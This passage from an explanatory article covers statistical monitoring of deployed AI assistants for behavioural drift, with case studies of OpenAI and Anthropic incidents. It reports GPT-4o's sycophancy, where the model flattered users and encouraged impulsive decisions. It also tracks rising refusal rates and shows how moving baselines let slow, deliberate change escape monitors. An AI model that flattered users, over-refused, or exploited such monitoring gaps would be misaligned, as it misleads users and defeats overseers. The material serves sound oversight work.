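| 100 | 9.0% | 7.6% | 83% | 12.9% | 0.5% |

With the fixed baseline, the expected rate crosses the limit after about 71 days. The first alarm usually comes much earlier, because a single high reading can trigger it. Half the time it comes within about 33 days, by which point the true rate has reached about 5.6%. With the moving baseline, the chart may well raise no alarm in all 100 days, although the refusal rate more than doubles.

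A moving baseline also gives the company little time to notice a sudden change. If the rate jumps from 4% to 5.5% and stays there, a fixed chart has about an 80% chance of raising an alarm in the next 28 days. A moving chart has only about a 25% chance, because every day at the new rate raises its average and widens its limits. After 28 days, the window contains only readings at the new rate, so the baseline has moved to about 5.5%.

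### Moving limits for agents that learn

Moving baselines exist because some systems are supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents, each a copy of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with its own memory of questions and answers. At each step the agents questioned one another and stored what they learned. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed during the simulation. Agents that favoured recent memories kept up with the changing answers much better than agents that didn't. The latter's accuracy on those ten questions fell to about 20%, the level of guessing.

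The researchers reduced the agents' answers at each step to a single number that tracked the state of the whole group. The fixed chart's limits came from steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the number fell below the lower limit and caused repeated alarms. The moving chart's limits came from the previous 200 steps, and most readings stayed within them.

The fixed chart detected a real change in the group of agents. Helm and colleagues count its alarms as false because the agents were learning what they were supposed to learn, but whether such an alarm is false depends on whether someone has already decided that the change is acceptable. Their argument for moving limits applies less well to an assistant's refusal rate, which has no obvious reason to keep rising.

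They also prove that a moving baseline absorbs any lasting shift after exactly one window length. The chart raises an alarm when the following ratio is too far from zero:

(today's reading − average of the window) / standard deviation of the window

If every reading rises by the same amount, the difference between today's reading and the average stays the same, and so does the standard deviation, so the ratio of the two doesn't change. Once the window contains only readings from after the shift, an alarm is therefore as likely as it was before the shift. A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if it takes its mean and standard deviation from a moving window. The only evidence of the shift in its running total is what accumulated while the shift was entering the window.

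The proof assumes that readings are independent and come from one distribution until the shift. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true in practice or in their own simulation, but they expect similar results for readings whose dependence fades with time. The deadline may not be exactly one window length when readings are correlated, but the basic reason for the absorption does not require independence. Slow deliberate change can also go unnoticed under a moving baseline. The researchers conjecture that no monitoring method can accept all legitimate changes and also detect all harmful ones.

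### A reference that is only a day old

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* puts a very short moving baseline to use on commercial services. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each request consisted of the single letter "x" and asked for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A year of such checks costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The alarm rule works as follows:

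1. Take the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them, which cover about a day each.
2. Average each token's log probability within each group, and take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Average these differences over all the tokens. This gives one test statistic per hour.
4. Calculate the running mean and standard deviation of the statistic over a window of 100 values, or about four days.
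5. Report a change if the statistic is at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and also greater than 1.0.

The fixed floor of 1.0 filters out small shifts on endpoints that are normally very steady. If the log probabilities are natural logarithms, as is usual, token probabilities must typically change by a factor of about 2.7 to exceed the floor. In the laboratory, log probabilities revealed even a single step of further training. The field rule is much less sensitive because it has to avoid false alarms in more than 1.7 million responses.

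The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models. The rate was 2.2 per endpoint per year for Fireworks and zero for OpenAI, though the researchers followed OpenAI's endpoints for a combined 6.9 years only. They had no list of true changes to check these results against. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the displayed tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens. The 37 alarms are good evidence that something changed at these endpoints, but they don't measure how many changes the rule missed.

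A reference this short can detect sudden, large changes. When the model changes, the latest group gradually fills with new responses, and the statistic peaks after 24 hours. The earlier group then fills with new responses too, and the statistic returns to normal after 48 hours. Unless the software leaves out the newest statistics, the high values also enter the running mean and standard deviation, which raises the threshold for detecting the change.

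The method can miss gradual changes. If the log probabilities move by a total of 5.0 evenly over ten days, the two groups differ by only about 0.5 on any day, and the statistic never reaches the floor. A provider that moves traffic to a new version a few per cent at a time could produce this pattern. The method also can't show whether today's model matches the one from four months ago. Storing 24 responses from an approved date and comparing new ones with them every week would fill this gap at almost no expense.

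### Using both kinds of baseline

The company can run a fixed and a moving chart side by side. It can widen both sets of limits from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations to keep the total number of false alarms about the same as for one chart. The combination of alarms suggests what kind of change occurred.

| Fixed chart | Moving chart | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A large, recent jump |
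| Alarm | No alarm | A slow rise, or an older jump that the moving chart has absorbed |
| No alarm | Alarm | A recent jump that stays within the original range |
| No alarm | No alarm | No change large enough for either chart to detect |

The third pattern could occur if the refusal rate had fallen slowly to 2% and then jumped to 6%. The fixed chart would probably not flag the jump because 6% is below its limit. The moving chart would be more likely to flag it because its baseline would have adjusted to the lower rate.

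Leaving a gap between the moving window and the current day delays the baseline from absorbing a change. Suppose the company leaves out the latest 28 days and uses the 28 before them. A jump to 5.5% then has no effect on the baseline for the first four weeks, so the chart has an 80% chance of detecting it in that time, the same as a fixed chart. In the slow rise of 0.05 points a day, the baseline average lags the current rate by 2.1 points instead of 0.7. After ten weeks, the chance of an alarm is about 9% a day, compared with 0.6% without the gap. But the chart needs 56 days of history and takes up to eight weeks to adjust to a change that the company wants to keep.

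Another safeguard is to limit how far the moving baseline can travel from an anchor, which is a baseline that someone has approved. The company could require a person to review the moving baseline if the 28-day average moves more than one point from the approved 4.0%. This cap acts as a second fixed baseline, applied to 28-day averages instead of daily readings. In the slow rise, it would trigger a review after about 35 days. The difference between two independent 28-day averages has a standard error of 0.32 points, so it will rarely exceed one point by chance. A cap of half a point would be too strict, because the difference would exceed it about 12% of the time even if nothing had changed.

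### Anchors that the team measures again

A fixed baseline usually consists of stored numbers, such as a mean of 4.0%. Those numbers become misleading if the measurement method changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) gives an example from a platform where people compare two models' answers. Across 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of them. A fixed baseline for each model would have suggested that those 17 were getting worse.

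The researchers then estimated the monthly change from pairs of other unchanged models and subtracted it. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall. The correction worked because the reference came from the same month, so the same change in voters' standards affected it.

The company can do something similar by storing conversations along with the numbers. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes an anchor set of this kind for automated graders, made up of fixed items that people label before monitoring begins and that the team never uses to calibrate the main monitor. The first grader scores every item once, and its average disagreement with the human labels becomes the baseline. A change in the assistant affects new conversations but not the stored ones, so any change in the stored items' scores comes from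 the grader. If the company replaces the grader, it can relabel the stored conversations and correct the old baseline instead of losing it.

Like an old probe set, stored items become less representative over time. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, updates its anchors using feedback from users, who mark each alert as right or wrong. Before adopting a new set, it tests the old and new anchors on the same 100 prompts. This check prevents some mistakes, but users can label only the alerts they receive, so the feedback includes false alarms but not missed changes. Updating the anchors on this feedback could gradually make the monitor less sensitive. The company should also test any new limits on past incidents that the old ones detected.

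### When to restart

NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend recalculating limits only if the process has changed significantly, the team can identify a real change that caused the shift, and the new level has lasted for an appropriate number of readings.

The guide illustrates the reasons with dice. The first 15 results are rolls of an ordinary die. The guide adds 20 to each of the next 12 rolls to represent a successful new treatment. The next three rolls use a different die, with only 10 added, to represent a later decline. An analyst who never recalculates the limits is likely to miss that decline, because the readings are still far above the old average. An analyst who recalculates after only four of the improved results gets false signals in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although nothing changes again until week 28. An analyst who waits, consults the team and recalculates from the start of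 the treatment can see the decline.

Four readings would be too few for the company as well. If it set three-standard-deviation limits from four days of data, the chance of a false alarm would average about 7% a day, even if the refusal rate were stable. A restarted baseline has to meet the same requirements for window length as the first one.

The second question is harder for a company that buys its model from a provider. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the name still refers to the same model but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases an earlier audit no longer describes the service, and nothing in the audit's result shows this. The same is true of a baseline, so the company should store the model name, system prompt, filter settings and grader version with each baseline, and check provider notices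 for replacements and redirects. Any documented change is a reason to consider restarting the baseline.

If the rate moves to a new level and stays there without a documented cause, the company should keep the approved baseline rather than restart it. It can add a temporary chart around the new level to detect further changes. At a rate of 7%, the approved chart would raise an alarm about every three days, and one open investigation can cover all of these alarms. The temporary chart needs an end date, or it will become the baseline without anyone's approval.

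Even documented restarts can hide a trend. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests as well as a fresh one. Its drift measure compares consecutive versions:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

An outcome can be an answer, a refusal or a transfer to a person. The measure is used to find requests that someone can then inspect, and a value above zero doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. In the earlier set of 1,000 probes, the assistant refuses 40 prompts half the time, so two runs of the same version would differ on about 20 prompts, giving a D of about 2%. The company needs to know this same-version value before it can interpret D for an update.

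Comparing each version only with the previous one is another kind of moving baseline. Suppose ten updates each raise the refusal rate by half a percentage point. No single update looks serious, but together they take the rate from 4% to 9%. The permanent set lets evaluators compare every new version with the first one too.

### Who approves a restart

Restarting a baseline involves deciding whether the new level is stable and whether it is acceptable. The monitoring team can judge stability from the readings, but statistics can't determine whether the level is acceptable. For example, a refusal rate of 7% may be very stable and still too high for users.

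The engineers who made a change usually know most about it, and NHS England and NHS Improvement advise analysts to consult them before recalculating limits. But the engineers also have an interest in the alarms stopping. A sensible division of work is for the monitoring team to propose the restart, the engineers to document the cause, and someone responsible for the effects on users to approve it. For an indicator such as unauthorised tool calls, the approver should be outside the team that released the change.

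Repeated restarts can turn worse behaviour into the norm. Suppose the company approves four restarts in two years, each after a rise of one percentage point. The baseline refusal rate goes from 4% to 8%. The upper limit rises by more, from 7.6% to about 12.4%, because readings vary more at higher rates. Each approval seems reasonable because the person signing it sees only a one-point rise. If the company restarts after every increase but never after a decrease, the baseline will rise even if nobody planned to accept more refusals.

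Two rules make this harder. Every request for a restart should show the change since the first approved baseline as well as the change since the last one. The company should also set a maximum average refusal rate, such as 6%, based on what its users can tolerate, not on past readings. In the example, the first two restarts would bring the baseline to 6%. The third would exceed the maximum, so the company would have to reduce refusals or openly decide to raise the maximum.

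## What a detected shift does and does not show

Suppose the grader labels 40 of today's 500 conversations as refusals. That is 8.0%, above the approved upper limit of 7.6%, so the chart raises an alarm. The alarm shows only that one reading fell outside the baseline interval. The company needs four premises to conclude that the model now refuses more often.

| Premise | Typical failure | Check |
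|---|---|---|
| The baseline represents ordinary behaviour | Behaviour was already changing during the window | Repeat the comparison with another window |
| The traffic mix is the same | Users send more requests of a kind the assistant often refuses | Reweight today's rates to the baseline mix |
| The grader is the same | The provider of the grading model has updated it | Re-grade stored outputs |
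| Chance is an unlikely explanation | An ordinary day produced a high reading | Grade a fresh sample |

As before, "the model" means everything between the prompt and the answer, including the system prompt and filters.

### A baseline that was already declining

Change-point checks can find a jump inside the window, but they may miss a slow decline that began before the first reading. For example, in the long conversations studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance started to fall at the first turn, before any reference period, so the readings that defined normal behaviour were already part of the decline. One of the study's monitors needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, but the first scheduled change came at turn 34.

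The company can repeat its comparison with an older window, or with outputs stored on the day the baseline was approved. If 8.0% is unusual compared with one month but ordinary compared with another, the alarm depends on which month the company chose.

### A different mix of requests

For a simpler traffic mix than the earlier one, suppose 70% of baseline requests are about coding and 30% about health. The assistant refuses 1% of the coding requests and 11% of the health requests:

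0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 11% = 4.0%

If the mix becomes half and half, and the assistant treats each kind of request as before, the total rises by half:

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 11% = 6.0%

To remove the effect of the mix, the company measures today's refusal rate for each kind of request and combines the rates using the baseline shares:

reweighted rate = Σ (baseline share × today's rate) = 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 11% = 4.0%

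The reweighted refusal rate estimates how often today's model would refuse if it received the baseline traffic. If the refusal rate for health requests had risen to 15%, the reweighted rate would be 5.2%.

A shift in the mix of requests can also hide a real change in behaviour. Suppose health requests fall to 10% of traffic while the assistant starts refusing 31% of them. The overall refusal rate is 0.9% + 3.1% = 4.0%, so the chart shows no change, although the refusal rate for health requests has almost tripled. The reweighted rate does show the change, because it rises to 10%.

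Reweighting becomes imprecise when one kind of request is scarce. If only 25 of the day's 500 conversations are about health, their refusal rate is very uncertain, but it still gets a weight of 30%. The reweighted rate then has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points from sampling alone, compared with 0.85 when the day's mix matches the baseline. The company can avoid this by grading extra health conversations.

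New kinds of request are harder to account for. Suppose photo editing grows to 10% of traffic, coding falls to 60%, and the assistant refuses a quarter of the photo requests. The overall refusal rate is 6.4%, but the reweighted rate is still 4.0% because photo editing was absent from the baseline and so gets no weight. Users do encounter more refusals, and the company has no record of how the assistant used to handle photo requests. The company should report these requests separately and start a new baseline for them.

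The mix can also change within a category. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at a large US retailer that uses a language model to score how well recommended products suit the item a customer is viewing. The monitor flagged 28.4% of recommendations in one production run and 20.3% in a labelled test set. One of the three types of recommendation made up a larger share of the production run, but reweighting the published rates to the test set's mix lowers 28.4% only to 28.1%, so almost all of the gap arises within the types. The researchers attribute the gap to broader coverage of the catalogue, more products that are rarely bought, and different candidate products.

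OpenAI had a similar problem with its models' habit of mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other modes. Mentions later fell, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes to the company retiring this personality in March 2026. Anyone looking only at total mentions could have concluded that the model had lost the habit. But GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, then mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality.

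### A different grader

An updated grader can be stricter, more lenient or worse. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma version seemed stricter, but the evidence was weak. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific reasons for each one. A person reading its explanations might therefore not have noticed the fault.

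Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each kind of failure. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the team can convert the old scores to the new scale. If the grader now ranks the items differently, no conversion works, and the team has to re-score the old items. If the grader no longer distinguishes good items from bad, the team shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a suitable set of stored items are enough to tell these cases apart.

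The company can separate a grader change from a model change by re-grading stored conversations. Suppose the grader has been updated and the average refusal rate over the latest seven days is 5.8%, which is 1.8 points, or 3.6 standard errors, above the 4.0% baseline. The company runs the new grader on the 14,000 baseline conversations. The old grader labelled 560 of them as refusals. The new one adds 160 and drops 20, for a total of 700, or 5.0%. The stored answers haven't changed, so the grader accounts for one point of the rise. The remaining 0.8 points is 1.6 standard errors, which chance could explain.

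The one-point correction has a standard error of only 0.1 points, because it is based on two labels for each conversation. But it applies only to the kinds of answer in the stored set. If the new model declines requests in a different style, the two graders may disagree about that style much more often. If the old grader is still available, the company should also run both graders on some recent conversations.

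A change to the grader's instructions needs the same check. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 scoring instructions that they had tuned for another model, it became barely better than guessing at separating good recommendations from bad ones (the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.84 to 0.53).

*Who Drifted* turns re-grading into a continuous procedure. The current grader regularly re-scores items from the human-labelled anchor set, and a running measure of evidence tracks whether the grader's disagreement with the labels has changed. A separate measure tracks the scores of new conversations and raises the main alarm. The procedure attributes a shift to the grader if the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, and otherwise to the system.

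In tests with a silent change of grader version, the procedure correctly identified the grader as the cause of the shift in all 60 runs. When the change was a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. If the grader doesn't re-score anchors often enough, the main alarm will sound long before the anchor scores reveal a change. The procedure also attributes the shift to the grader whenever both alarms sound close together, so it can miss a real decline in the product that happens at the same time as a grader change.

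### A fresh sample

Readings that raise an alarm tend to overstate the change. Suppose the true refusal rate has risen from 4% to 5.5%. Most readings stay below the limit of 7.6%, and those that exceed it average about 8.1%. On an alarm day, the rise therefore looks like about four points when it is really 1.5. The company should estimate the size of a change from readings taken after the alarm.

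The monitoring team can also grade another 500 conversations from the same day. If the rate in the new sample is about 4%, the first sample's rate was probably high by chance. If it is also about 8%, the day really was unusual, but the team needs data from later days to see whether the change lasts.

### Probes and live traffic together

Once re-grading has ruled out the grader, comparing probe readings with live traffic narrows the cause.

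| Probe set | Live traffic | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Shifted | A change to the model, system prompt or filters | Send the probes directly to the provider's model, bypassing the product |
| Shifted | Steady | A change in how the assistant handles requests that are rare in live traffic, special treatment of the probes, or a change in mix that cancels the shift | Compare the probes with live requests of the same kind |
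| Steady | Shifted | A new mix, a new kind of request, or a change that the probes don't cover, such as behaviour late in long conversations | Reweight, then read the refused conversations |
| Steady | Steady | No change large enough for either to detect | State the smallest detectable shift |

### What an alarm is worth

A false alarm rate of 0.27% doesn't mean that an alarm has a 99.73% chance of being right. That chance also depends on how often real changes occur. With daily readings and three-standard-deviation limits, the company should expect 365 × 0.0027, or about one false alarm a year per indicator. Suppose there are also 0.86 real changes a year and the chart catches all of them:

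share of alarms that are real = 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.99) = 47%

The figure of 0.86 is the yearly rate of suspected changes per endpoint in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It is only an illustration here, because the changes were unconfirmed and were in token probabilities, not refusal rates.

| Situation | False alarms a year | Real changes caught a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
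| Exact limits, every change caught | 0.99 | 0.86 | 47% |
| Exact limits, half of changes caught | 0.99 | 0.43 | 30% |
| Limits from a 28-day baseline, every change caught | 2.1 | 0.86 | 29% |
| 20 independent indicators with exact limits, each change affecting one | 19.7 | 0.86 | 4% |

Chauvin and colleagues judge a detector by adding the probability of a false alarm when nothing has changed to the probability of missing a change. This sum is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't account for how often changes happen, which a team needs to know to interpret an alarm.

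A second alarm within a week makes a lasting change much more likely. The chance of a second alarm would be 93% if the refusal rate had risen permanently to 7%, and 1.9% if nothing had changed and the limits were exact. A second alarm is therefore about 50 times as likely after a real change, which raises the probability of such a change from 47% to about 98%. If the week passes without one, the probability of a lasting change falls to about 6%, although a fault that lasted one day is still possible. With limits estimated from a 28-day baseline, a second alarm is only about eight times as likely after a real change, because false alarms from such limits tend to recur.

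Some monitors raise an alarm almost as often when nothing has changed as when something has. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, one rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 Llama conversations that contained a planned change and in 6 of 12 that didn't, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a change by only 1.2. For a Gemma model, the same rule raised an alarm in 16 of 18 conversations with a change and 3 of 12 without, which multiplies the odds by 3.6.

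The share of real alarms also depends on what the team counts as real. Experts at the retailer reviewed 116 of MOSS's alerts about individual recommendations and judged 98 worth acting on, but only 65 met the strict definition of a bad recommendation.

### What silence is worth

A month without an alarm is evidence of stability only if the team states the smallest shift it would have detected. For example, Nesen and colleagues' drift monitor warns if the share of flagged recommendations in one run is at least 15 points above the seven-day average, or if the seven-day average is at least 10 points above the 30-day average. The 30-day average includes the latest seven days, so after a lasting jump, the gap between the two averages peaks after a week at 23/30 of the jump. Without random variation, a jump of less than about 13 points would therefore trigger neither warning. The researchers call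 these thresholds initial heuristics and have not yet measured detection delays or false alarm rates.

A shift is harder to detect when the behaviour is rare. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an 80% chance of distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires roughly 4,000 independent replies per model. If a smaller study finds no difference, that is very weak evidence that the rates are the same.

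Equivalence testing makes it possible to support a claim of no important change. An ordinary test assumes that nothing has changed and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test assumes that the change is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to show that it is smaller. The company might use it as follows:

1. Choose the largest change that would not matter, such as one percentage point in either direction.
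2. Test whether the data rule out a rise of one point or more, at the 5% level.
3. Test whether they rule out a fall of one point or more, also at the 5% level.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

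Suppose the average refusal rate is 4.3% after an update, compared with 4.0% in the 28-day baseline. If the 4.3% comes from seven days, the 90% interval for the change is −0.5 to 1.1 points. If it comes from 28 days, the interval is −0.2 to 0.8. An ordinary significance test finds no change in either case, but only the 28-day interval rules out a change of one point. Even if the true change were zero, the company would need about 25 days of data in both the baseline and the period after the update for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point change, and almost 100 days in each for the same chance of ruling out a half-point change.

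Kaplan reports the result as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Readers can then decide whether the bound is small enough for their purposes. For Qwen with reasoning on, training in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful changed the self-interest rate by no more than 3 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the data couldn't rule out a change of 5 points, so "no drift detected" was much weaker evidence that behaviour hadn't changed. A bound applies only to the settings tested. The same Qwen weights were 30 points less aligned with reasoning off.

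Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that something changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that grade essays, and none passed its test for unchanged agreement scores. For four of them, the interval for the change excluded zero, so agreement had changed, rising in some cases and falling in others. The interval for the fifth included zero but was too wide to establish equivalence, so agreement may or may not have changed.

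### Real changes that don't matter, and small ones that do

With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. If the company ran its 1,000 probes 24 times before an update and 24 times after, a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the refusal rate would be more than three standard errors. If live traffic matched the probes, that rise would mean about 150 extra refusals among 50,000 conversations a day. The company might accept these refusals if the requests were harmful, but not if they came from people asking about an overdose.

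The refusal rate alone can't settle that, so someone has to read the conversations whose outcome changed. *RADE* notes a related limit of its own drift measure, which can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, an assistant that still answers a medical question but now gives the wrong dose would show no drift on this measure.

The importance of a shift also depends on how many people use the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. A harmful behaviour that affected one user in 10,000 would have reached 50,000 people a week, but a daily sample of a few hundred conversations would not have detected it. A team should therefore base its margin on the harm a change could do, and set it before seeing the data. Kaplan used five points as a reference but acknowledges not fixing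 it in advance.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

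The update combined several changes to training, each beneficial on its own as far as OpenAI could tell. One added a reward for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

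A longer baseline for the existing indicators would not have helped, because none of them measured the behaviour that changed. The user trial detected a difference, but OpenAI interpreted it as an improvement. Thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training reward and the trial's results, so the trial was a weak check on a model that had learned to please users.

An indicator for sycophancy with its own baseline probably would have helped. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. Running the same sycophancy probes on each version would have shown how much sycophancy normally varied between updates. Five versions would have given only a rough range, but a change that users noticed within days would probably have stood out. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavioural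 problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In August 2025, three faults made some of Claude's responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some people had consistently bad results while others noticed nothing.

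Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in the overall failure rate. Suppose a task normally fails 4% of the time, and 14% of the time on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 4.00% to 4.08%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 950,000 independent requests before the fault and as many after it. With a separate record for each type of server, about 125 requests from each would be enough. A baseline broken down by server would therefore have helped far more than a longer one. *Who Drifted* reports the same effect in simulation, where a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a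 mild decline in one topic, but a monitor with a separate record for each topic did.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Such characters are so rare in these answers during normal operation that a simple count across all traffic would have revealed the fault quickly. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. The third fault was a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. It appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated settings, so even a good probe set could have missed it if run under the wrong conditions.

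User complaints might have given an earlier warning. They began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. If complaints had risen by one standard deviation of their daily count, a CUSUM chart would typically have raised an alarm in about ten days. News coverage and social media also affect complaints, so such an alarm would have justified an investigation but would not have shown that the model's behaviour had changed. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Marking every system change on the chart would have made the connection easier to see.

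### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. The API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected, so the results of probes sent through it would have stayed steady while Claude Code users saw worse results.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower performance on most tasks, which it considered an acceptable tradeoff. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had detected the drop but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

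On 26 March, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn of any session that had once been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Tests on fresh sessions could not detect the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. InfoQ (2026) adds that employees were using different builds from the public. A longer baseline from those builds would not have described the public version. The company needed a separate indicator for resumed sessions in the public version.

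On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final responses under 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, detecting the drop with 80% power would take about 3,800 independent tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

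InfoQ reports that an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed ordinary logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic describes similar symptoms in its account but does not confirm all of her claims. The order in which an agent reads and edits files is easy to measure, so a baseline for it might have revealed the change before anyone knew the cause.

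An investigation into an apparent decline may find several causes rather than a single fault. In October 2025, OpenAI examined complaints that its coding agent Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large problem that would explain a consistent decline. The team attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.
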